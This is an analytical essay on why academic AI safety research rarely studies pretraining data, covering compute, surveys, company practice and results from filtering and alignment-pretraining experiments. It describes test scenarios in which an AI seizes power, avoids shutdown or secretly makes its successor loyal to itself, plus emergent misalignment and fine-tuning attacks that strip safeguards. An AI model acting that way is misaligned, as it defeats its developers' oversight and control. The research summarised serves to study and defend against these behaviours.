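The review lists 2 outputs on alignment at pretraining time and 16 on alignment afterwards, but this is less direct support for the second premise than it appears, because the works are sorted oddly. The 2 pretraining entries are *Unsupervised Elicitation* and *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and neither title mentions pretraining. According to a note, *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, "sort of" belongs there too, but the review lists it under stories about AI. The filtering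 study by O'Brien and colleagues appears twice, under data filtering and under harm reduction for open-weight models. Four works labelled as pretraining interventions are in the unlearning section.

The whole review gives a better estimate. Its agendas contain 772 listings, excluding the separate lists of company outputs. Judging by title or sub-heading, at least eight different works, about 1 per cent of the listings, clearly concern pretraining: three on filtering or otherwise improving the data, *Alignment Pretraining*, and the four in the unlearning section.

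A very generous count would raise the figure to 61 listings, or 8 per cent. It would include everything under data filtering, stories about AI, data poisoning, synthetic data and data quality (24 listings together), plus data attribution (12), the development of models during training (14), harm reduction for open-weight models (5), alignment at pretraining time (2) and the four unlearning works. This total is certainly too high, because much of the research on synthetic data and data quality concerns the examples that developers use for fine-tuning.

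The review does not separate academics from companies. It has lists for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but many of the same papers reappear among the research agendas, mixed with everyone else's. The overall share of pretraining research still limits how much of it academics can be doing. Academics wrote three-quarters of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected. If they also wrote three-quarters of the works in the review, including all 61 in the generous count, those 61 would be only 11 per cent of their listed works. The academic share may be lower, because the review includes many blog posts from non-profit groups and independent researchers. If it were half, the limit would be 16 per cent.

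The remaining listings include work other than post-training research. Evaluations and interpretability, excluding interpretability work on data attribution and model development, account for 359 listings, just under half of the total. Nearly all of this work examines an existing model. Another 65 listings are theory, much of which involves no model.

The second premise is therefore probably true as a description. Academic safety researchers would have to be very unlike the rest of the field for pretraining to be more than a small part of their work. But if scarce compute keeps academics away from pretraining, companies should study it more, and none of these counts can show whether they do.

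This conclusion also depends on how Arb Research found its papers. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the compilers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums. They used a language model to help filter about 3,300 candidate links, then went through the remaining ones by hand. This search could easily miss a paper on pretraining data that discusses toxicity or data curation instead of safety. The compilers warn that a paper's omission is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant.

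Readers also found errors. A member of AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, pointed out that the three titles listed for it did not exist, although the links led to real work. A critique of the group's approach also seemed to be invented, and its web address was a placeholder. The compilers have since replaced the titles, but other mistakes remain. For one paper on "inoculation prompting", the review names Nevan Wichers as first author in one section and Said Boulite in another. Wrong titles and names hardly affect the number of listings, but they would make it harder to use the review to look up where authors work.

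### How to count papers by training stage

Newer catalogues also do not group pretraining research together. *The Guardrail* (2026), a website that uses a language model to sort new preprints, has ten main areas, including interpretability, evaluations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not pretraining. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, sorts work by research area and explicitly avoids grouping it by stage of a model's life. This helps readers find related papers, but it scatters pretraining research across many headings.

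A better count could begin with the 2,328 conference papers, since the compilers have published the full list, their code and the classifier's reasons for each decision. Reviewers would read the papers and record the training stage, the authors' affiliations and the compute used. They should also read a random sample of the papers that the classifier put under ethics, reliability or general capabilities, to estimate how much data-level safety work it missed.

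A second collection would show how much the result depends on which conferences were chosen. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author began with about 350, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read those that seemed to be about safety. This method includes preprints, but it favours papers that cite the established safety literature, and researchers from the data-curation community may not cite it. Claude also gave each paper a score for "Compute Requirements", but the database's author advises against relying much on the scores, so they could at most help to select papers for a closer look.

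For each paper, the coder should record both what the researchers trained themselves (nothing, a fine-tuned model, a continued-pretraining run, a midtraining run or a model from scratch) and which training stage their findings are about. These need separate labels because researchers can study the effects of pretraining data with downloaded models. If a project includes several kinds of training, the coder should record them all, not just the first one the abstract mentions.

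The rule for assigning papers to institutions changes the results a lot. Google DeepMind led 42 of the conference papers and had at least one author on 107. MATS, a fellowship programme that is neither a university nor a company, was credited with the most papers, at 48. Its fellows each receive $12,000 for compute, according to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, so a coder who counts them as academics will overstate what universities can afford. Hao and colleagues would assign a joint paper to the senior author's sector, while Besiroglu and colleagues would count it as a collaboration. A coder who records every author's institution can apply both rules and compare the results.

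One way to collect affiliations is to extract them from the PDFs of conference papers, as *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does. Some affiliations will be missing, and dropping those papers could bias the count. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, found through manual checks that many papers with unknown affiliations were joint work by academics and companies. Joint papers matter here because a university researcher with access to a company's cluster does not face a university's limits, so coders should also record who provided the hardware.

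Compute will be the hardest to recover. In a random sample of 519 papers from NeurIPS 2021, Besiroglu and colleagues could estimate training compute for only 109 models. Hao and colleagues got much better results by surveying authors, who supplied GPU-hours for 281 of 312 papers. GPT-4o mini failed to extract nearly nine-tenths of that information from the papers themselves. For work involving pretraining, the number of parameters (*N*) and tokens (*D*) would often be enough to estimate total compute roughly with the formula 6*ND*.

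Coders could do all of this with a random sample instead of reading all 2,328 papers. If they read 500 randomly chosen academic safety papers and found 10 with pretraining experiments, the true share would probably be between 1 and 4 per cent, which is precise enough to settle the second premise for these conferences.

Comparing academic papers with company papers requires a larger sample. If 2 per cent of academic papers and 5 per cent of company papers involved pretraining, a researcher would need nearly 600 papers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most 232 of the conference papers, counting every co-author. The company sample would have to include other firms, preprints and technical reports, so it would no longer be comparable with an academic sample drawn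 only from conferences.

### Papers that are hard to place

Data attribution estimates how much individual training documents contributed to something a model does. One method is to train many models on different subsets of the data and compare them, which can take a great deal of compute. Another is to calculate roughly how a single trained model would have changed without a given document. This requires the training data but no new pretraining. Both methods answer questions about pretraining data, so a coder who classifies by subject would put all 12 data attribution outputs in the Shallow Review under pretraining, while one who classifies by the training the researchers did might put most of them under post-training methods.

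*Small-to-Large Generalization*, by Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry, is one of OpenAI's outputs in the review. According to its subtitle, training data influence models consistently across scale. If the researchers trained small models to predict what happens in large ones, the paper is a pretraining study, but possibly one that a university could afford. Anyone coding the papers for the review would have to record model size as well as training stage. Otherwise, the paper would look like evidence that academics can do full-scale pretraining experiments.

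Midtraining causes a different problem, because many classifications have no category for it. Hao and colleagues, for example, use only pretraining, post-training and inference. *Alignment Pretraining* is easy enough to classify, since Tice and colleagues trained most of their main models from scratch. A study that started every version from a released pretrained model and redid only the midtraining would be harder to classify, though it would still be data-level work, at about a tenth of the compute.

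Counting that study as pretraining would make academics seem to have more compute than they do, while counting it as post-training would leave a data-level experiment out of the count. Midtraining needs its own category, and so does continued pretraining, which takes even less compute. These studies are hard to classify. The Shallow Review, for example, files *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* under unlearning and *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* under stories about AI, although both titles describe training a model on documents. A coder can find out which model each team started from and how much text it used only by reading the methods sections.

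Unlearning is usually a post-training method, but Arb Research's definition also includes ways of preventing a model from learning dangerous knowledge. One of the four pretraining interventions in this section is *Gradient Routing* by Alex Cloud and colleagues, which masks some gradients during training. Gradients determine how each parameter changes, so masking them can confine what a model learns from certain documents to one part of the network, which developers could then remove.

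Training a language model in this way might use exactly the same text as ordinary training, so the experiment would need a pretraining run without being a data-level intervention. It belongs with pretraining in the argument about compute, because the team has to pay for the run, but it doesn't count as evidence of what better data can achieve. A coder who relied on the topic label would group it with the other unlearning papers and miss the pretraining run.

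## Whether scarce compute causes the pattern

The third premise is that academics favour post-training methods because compute is scarce. Even a complete count of safety papers could not show why they favour these methods. The premise implies that the same researchers would have run data-level experiments with more GPU-hours but the same skills, colleagues, deadlines and opinions about which problems matter.

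Suppose a university group receives 60,000 H100-hours, roughly what Tice and colleagues needed to train three models from scratch. The group could run a similar pretraining comparison, or it could do more than 1,700 fine-tuning runs of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Scarce compute explains the focus on post-training to the extent that groups with this much compute would choose the pretraining experiment.

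Scarce compute may also be a real obstacle whose removal would change nothing by itself, because other obstacles remain. For example, a group with neither GPUs nor anyone who can keep a large training run going will not pretrain a model if it receives only the GPUs.

### How a compute shortage could shape research

Scarce compute could cause the pattern most directly by leading researchers to drop pretraining experiments once they work out the cost. Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, worked with O'Brien and colleagues on their filtering study. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reports her view that such work is rare in public research because it is too expensive and time-consuming for most academic and non-profit groups. Biderman knows the costs first-hand, though her organisation would also benefit if funders agreed with her.

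A compute shortage could also change who works at universities. Researchers who want to do large training runs may take jobs at companies, leaving behind those who are content to work with finished models. This could happen without anyone abandoning a project. Giving the remaining academics more GPU-hours might then have little effect, because they would never have wanted to pretrain.

Scarce compute can also push academics toward post-training methods more slowly, through habit. Supervisors teach the methods they know, students write software for those methods, and reviewers come to expect them. Allen and Taufer suggest that universities may concentrate hiring, equipment and graduate courses in areas where outside funding seems available, and that academics who need grants for promotion may study what is fundable. They raise this as a concern that surveys should test. If habits like these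 grew out of scarce compute, they could outlast it by years, and a group with a large new compute allocation might keep fine-tuning.

Surveys that ask researchers which projects they have dropped will miss part of the effect, because they rarely reach people who have left, and researchers who never considered pretraining won't have a dropped pretraining project to report.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

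At least five other causes would produce the same pattern even without a shortage of compute. They lead to different predictions about what academics would do with more GPU-hours and what researchers do at companies that already have plenty.

| Explanation | Academics receive more GPU-hours | Companies with ample compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | More data-level work | More data-level work than at universities |
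| Commercial training data are secret | Little change | More data-level work than at universities |
| Few academics can manage large training runs | Little change without new staff | More data-level work than at universities |
| Finished models are easy to obtain | Little change | Mostly post-training work |
| Post-training gives faster results | Some change, because runs finish sooner | Mostly post-training work |
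| Researchers think alignment happens in post-training | Little change | Mostly post-training work |

Companies have engineers and access to their own training data as well as compute, so if they did a lot of data-level work, nobody could tell which advantage was responsible. Finding that they do little would be more informative, because it would suggest that convenience, speed or belief matters even where compute is plentiful.

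Company secrecy only partly limits academic research on data filtering. Academics can run controlled experiments on open datasets such as the one used to train Olmo 3, but they cannot test how a filter would change a commercial model's training data. They also cannot find out which experiments companies have already done. Biderman told Goldman that companies could do filtering research, "and who knows if they do it".

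Speed would matter even with more hardware, since each full run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 H100s. Academics may also doubt that a bigger experiment is worth the wait. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* notes that Hao and colleagues linked GPU resources to publication and citations, but its title indicates a different conclusion for leading NLP papers.

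Many researchers treat alignment as something that happens after pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), although a study of pretraining data, describes intervening on an already pretrained model as "a standard approach". Anthropic similarly says that pretraining gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, its language capabilities, and that "substantial post-training" was meant to align its behaviour with the company's written constitution. This view may be correct, or it may be a habit from years when few people had enough compute to test the alternative.

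### What researchers reported in 2022

The most detailed survey of what limits AI researchers is by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Gelles and colleagues listed 27,172 authors with American affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, then added 3,894 people in technical AI jobs whom they found through LinkedIn. They sent most of the invitations in June 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial replies, from less than 2 per cent of the people on the list. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

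Ninety per cent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project of the previous five years. Fifty-two per cent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent said so of unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

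The survey questions about changed plans come closest to showing what researchers would have done with more compute. Respondents reported how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects for lack of compute, data or available researchers. They rejected and abandoned projects significantly more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

A lack of compute still affected many of the researchers. More than half had rejected a project because of it (43 per cent never had), and 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one. We would expect such revisions if researchers planned a pretraining run, saw the price and fine-tuned an existing model instead. But they could equally have used a smaller dataset or fewer random seeds, and the published results do not distinguish between these changes.

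Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say their compute needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions. CSET also found that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry. This is evidence against the idea that researchers who want to pretrain models leave universities because compute is scarce, although those who had already left would have answered as industry researchers.

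Respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their most demanding project worried more about future access to compute, changed plans more often because they lacked it, and were more likely to consider it an important factor in leaving academia. The academics who used the most compute were the most worried group in the survey.

For pretraining research, the respondents who matter most are the heaviest users of compute. The experiment by Tice and colleagues used about 60,000 GPU-hours, which would have put it in the survey's second-highest band. The top two bands began at 50,001 GPU-hours and had so few respondents that Gelles and colleagues merged them for one of their analyses. The average respondent worked on a much smaller scale, so the survey's headline result is weak evidence about experiments of this size.

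Gelles and colleagues suggest that self-selection may explain the difference, since researchers who choose topics that need a lot of compute run into limits that others never notice. One respondent would have loved more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Compute clearly influenced this person's choice of topic, yet they could truthfully have answered "never" to a question about rejected projects.

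The survey is also more than four years old and covered AI researchers generally, including 151 in computer vision and 72 in robotics. It did not ask about safety. According to Allen and Taufer, the training compute of notable AI models doubles about every five months. Companies built almost nine-tenths of the notable models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Academics who want to experiment on something close to a leading model are much further behind than in 2022.

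However, an experiment of a given size has become easier to run. Faster chips and free training software may have made the talent shortage that respondents reported in 2022 less of an obstacle to small pretraining studies.

Later surveys of academic hardware do not establish whether scarce compute causes the pattern. Khandelwal and colleagues thought that most of their respondents would run more expensive experiments if they could, but those might just be larger fine-tuning runs. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still called for surveys, interviews or workshops to find out how funding and infrastructure affect what computing researchers study. A useful survey question for safety researchers would be what they would do with a specific allocation, such as 60,000 H100-hours without extra staff.

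### Safety research at companies with ample compute

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared safety research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research at six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They sorted these into eight topics and divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors.

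The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues define alignment as post-training work, meaning fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Testing also starts from an existing model. These companies can pretrain models, so a lack of hardware doesn't easily explain their choice of topics.

Strauss and colleagues attribute these priorities to commercial incentives and to ideas about existential risk from AI, neither of which depends on academic budgets. But they mainly examined whether researchers study AI products after release, and they did not make pretraining data a separate topic, so a study of filtering could have been counted under any of several headings. Research on bias, some of which deals with training data, made up a much larger share of the universities' work than of the companies'.

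The six universities are also unusual because they include Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which probably have better hardware than most of the institutions in the academic surveys. Strauss and colleagues add that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories, so both groups may share the same ideas about what alignment research should involve.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the category that fit it best. The largest categories were improving human feedback (39 per cent), interpretability (24 per cent), robustness (13 per cent) and safety evaluations (11 per cent).

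The interpretability figure is particularly hard to explain by scarce compute. Delaney and colleagues note that this research suits universities because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to papers. Yet companies that could afford almost any experiment also devoted about a quarter of their safety papers to it. In the July 2026 survey of conference papers, which used a broader definition, interpretability made up 28 per cent of safety papers from all kinds of institutions.

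None of the 11 categories that Delaney and colleagues used was about pretraining data. A paper on filtering that data would have fit best under unlearning or "safety by design", which had two papers each. In a footnote on unlearning, they call training on data without dangerous information "likely to be less effective", because the model might infer the missing facts from other text and removing too much text could make it worse at everything. If many researchers shared this view in 2024, more compute would not have led them to run filtering experiments.

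Companies may also prefer post-training for reasons academics do not share. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful, so it pays for itself. They do not expect unlearning to make models more useful, except by allowing companies to use them in more settings, and the same is presumably true of filtering out dangerous knowledge. A university group with a company's hardware would have no product to sell and might choose differently.

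### Filtering that companies do without publishing papers

Published papers could give the wrong impression of what companies do. Biderman told Goldman that companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models because of competition and copyright. She pointed to the documentation for an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. A count of research papers would have missed this safety work.

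In August 2025, Anthropic published a fuller account of its own experiments, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small fine-tuned classifier for the full pretraining corpus because the large model that scored best in early tests would have cost too much to run on that much text. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to keep the two equal in size.

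At the filter setting Chen and colleagues chose, the model's accuracy on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues call the model "medium" in size but don't give its parameter count or the size of its dataset.

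Neither of the two studies of company research could have counted this work. Strauss and colleagues stopped collecting papers in March 2025, and Delaney and colleagues excluded research that companies shared in forms other than papers, such as this blog post. Companies therefore do more data-level work than those studies suggest, but it is impossible to say how much more while most of it stays secret.

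The American company Reflection AI provides a useful contrast because it has described its training process at length. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

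or roughly a hundred times as much as one run by O'Brien and colleagues.

The report covers safety filtering of the pretraining data in one paragraph. Reflection AI removed duplicate passages, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal details. It deferred filters for individual harms until future models. The finished model answered 52 per cent of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1 per cent for human experts. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material but covers laboratory knowledge that could be misused.

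Reflection AI put far more effort into safety after pretraining. For supervised fine-tuning, its developers repeatedly trained a model, searched for prompts that made it behave badly, and added them to the data for the next round. They then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests, including attempts to trick the model and dangerous uses of software tools.

A biology filter for Beam would have needed far less compute than Reflection AI used for reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering pipeline used about 2,900 H100-hours for a training set of 550 billion tokens. If compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, filtering Beam's data would take about 125,000 H100-hours. Reflection AI's main reinforcement learning run used 10,500 newer and faster GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. The company is therefore unlikely to have left out the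 filter for lack of compute. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for such a short description, since the company says it has yet to build more specific filters. But Beam was its first open-weight model, and older companies may well filter more thoroughly.

Pretraining costs much more than fine-tuning, and the difference matters even to rich companies. Reflection AI could retrain its model after each round of attacks because fine-tuning is quick and cheap. Repeating the pretraining each time would have been far too expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes joint research with AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a company that wanted one version of a model with advanced virology and another without it would have to pretrain both. For the company's largest models, that would be prohibitively expensive.

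The researchers responded by looking for a kind of pretraining that needed less compute. They gave a model separate groups of neurons for virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects, and let only the relevant group learn from text on each subject. Deleting a group then removed most of what the model had learned about that subject. With four subjects, one training run produced a model that could be set up in 16 ways by keeping or deleting each group. They tested the method at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used it in any of its commercial models. Academics could get enough compute to work at the lower end of that size range, so scarce compute alone does not force them to give up pretraining research.

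### Affordable experiments that remain rare

Price does not seem to be the main barrier. If it were, academics interested in training data should be running many of the experiments they can afford, such as filtering comparisons on 1-billion-parameter models and simple midtraining comparisons on larger ones. Yet even on a very generous count, research related to pretraining made up only 8 per cent of the listings in the Shallow Review.

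The best defence of the compute explanation is that small models may not show the behaviours safety researchers care about. If so, the experiments academics have enough compute to run would not be worth running, and the lack of interest in them would be a result of scarce compute. This argument is more convincing for long tasks with software tools than for toxic text or refusals. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. The group, largely from Carnegie Mellon University, built safety measures into the pretraining data of SafeLM, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, and presented the work at NeurIPS.

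Larger experiments seem to depend on special access to hardware. O'Brien and colleagues needed a $476,000 compute contract for theirs. But they wanted to study filtering before they had the hardware, so although they needed the compute, their case doesn't show that it would attract other groups to the subject. A better test would compare what groups study before and after they receive large allocations.

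Scarce compute is therefore most convincing as an explanation for the lack of academic research on full-scale pretraining. Pretraining experiments with 7 billion parameters need more compute than typical academic groups have, and the heaviest academic users in the CSET survey were the most worried about access. Scarce compute is much less convincing as an explanation for the lack of work on small models and midtraining, because many academics have enough compute for these but few study them. Most CSET respondents had more trouble finding people and data than compute, and companies with plenty of hardware also publish mainly on finished models. More GPU-hours alone would probably help the few groups that already want to pretrain, while most others would run larger versions of their current experiments.

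## What experiments on pretraining data have found

The fourth premise is that better training data can do things that fine-tuning and steering cannot. Testing it requires comparing the two approaches, preferably after someone has tried to undo the safety training, because many post-training safeguards look effective until then.

Korbak and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored training text by how well it fitted human preferences and trained models to predict text given its score, so that a user could later ask for high-scoring text. According to Maini and colleagues, these models produced less toxic text than fine-tuned ones but had only about 100 million parameters. Four studies published since 2025 have tested changes to pretraining data on models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters.

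### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from a collection of biology papers that experts had judged relevant to biological threats. They gave about 15,000 of these papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and asked it to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They then used the same model to check whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Many laboratory terms are common throughout biology, so O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its uses were in hazardous papers.

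In tests, the list caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably much higher on the web, where hazardous documents are rarer than in the test sets. The strict filter, which removed every flagged document, discarded 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents.

The milder filter differed only in midtraining, where a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise dangerous biology outside scientific journals. It removed a document if any part scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even at this cautious threshold, it reduced the share of midtraining documents removed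 to 5 per cent.

The model trained on unfiltered text answered 52.8 per cent of questions correctly on the four-option test of hazardous biology. The score fell to 39.9 per cent with the strict filter and 41.2 per cent with the milder one. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so each filter removed a little less than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

The true loss of knowledge was probably larger, because many of the test's questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that the unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent and the strictly filtered one 34.7 per cent. They also tested the models without showing them the options together, comparing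 the probability each model gave to each answer. The unfiltered model then scored 36.3 per cent and the strictly filtered one 24.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Average scores on four general tests changed by less than two points with either filter.

O'Brien and colleagues found that, before anyone tampered with the models, filtering pretraining data worked about as well as circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes dangerous text while leaving them unchanged on harmless text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better when the model could not see the options. If nobody could alter a model after its release, these results would give developers little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

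Filtering and post-training safeguards differed much more once the models were fine-tuned. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of the material the filter was designed to remove, whereas attackers could undo earlier post-training safeguards within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles teach almost no dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model's weights. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

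O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data. The hazardous-knowledge tests and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material is fairly harmless. Compiling dangerous documents would require rarer expertise.

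Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models each question with and without the abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool might find the same information, although a person could use that tool too. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

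### Adding examples of good behaviour

Specialised knowledge of virology comes from a small fraction of the training documents, but a model's general behaviour could have many sources. Tice and colleagues studied one possible source, the many stories and essays online in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that acts as an AI assistant may imitate what it has read about such systems.

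Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the test questions from AI safety essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook. Each question puts an AI system in a difficult situation and offers two actions, one acceptable and one that would help the system gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. In one example, a system designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values.

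For each of the 2,671 questions based on essays and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar choice and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. Tice and colleagues produced no documents for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook, so these questions test whether the effect extends to situations outside the added documents. For the filtered model, they used a keyword list that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents.

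The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the post-trained models also received a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation, that described them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| Pretraining data | Base model, essays and podcasts | Base model, textbook | After post-training, essays and podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
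| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary base model's 45 per cent may mean that it had no clear preference, not that it had learned to misbehave. Its answers also depended more on the order of the options than the other models' answers did, which supports this reading. The 9 per cent result is clearer evidence of a preference, because a model can score that low only by consistently preferring the acceptable action. The low score on the textbook questions shows that the model had not simply memorised the right answer to each scenario.

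Most of this advantage remained after the models went through identical post-training. With the system prompt, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The advantage from filtering shrank to about six points. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same.

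Models trained with the added documents scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower across seven tests of general ability, depending on when in training Tice and colleagues added the documents. The version that had them from the start lost the most, and its score on a set of elementary science questions fell from 85 to 74 per cent. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to chance.

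The behavioural effect may also be narrow. Tice and colleagues tried two other collections of documents, both fiction with admirable AI or AI-like characters, and these worked much less well than documents closely resembling the test situations. Even the textbook questions came from the same language model and dealt with many of the same risks. All the questions asked the model to choose between two described actions, so they did not measure what it would do in practice.

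Adding documents about good behaviour to the training data did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning, one model that had been trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

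### Teaching models to recognise harm

Maini and colleagues took a different approach from both of these studies, pretraining SafeLM on harmful subjects in a form meant to also teach it how to respond. A classifier and a language model each scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. The researchers used the higher score, rephrasing pages that scored 1 to 3 and converting those that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues and articles on ethics.

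They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and selects the most probable of the rest.

To find out which of these measures mattered, Maini and colleagues trained a series of models, each with more of them than the last. Every model then received the same kind of safety fine-tuning, after which it refused most harmful requests, whatever its pretraining data. They next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

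| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rephrased harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The full system, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues found that removing all the harmful pages from the pretraining data made the model less safe than leaving them in. They conclude that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Refusal dialogues lowered the attack success rate by 8.5 points and articles on ethics lowered it by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues say the articles brought the largest gain. Adding tags, the last step, lowered the rate by 11.6 points, but this gain is not purely an effect of the training data, because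 the tags were designed to work with SafeBeam, which changes how the model generates text.

Maini and colleagues used the tags to compare pretraining and fine-tuning directly. When they added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8 per cent when the tags were already in the pretraining data. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, although the two models also saw very different amounts of tagged text.

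In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University argue that a model trained only on safe text can still produce harmful answers by combining harmless facts. To show this, they invented a small world of drugs and their effects. Some sentences stated what a drug does, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Others started from the effect and named a drug that causes it. Only sentences that started from a dangerous effect counted as harmful, because they would tell a poisoner which drug to use.

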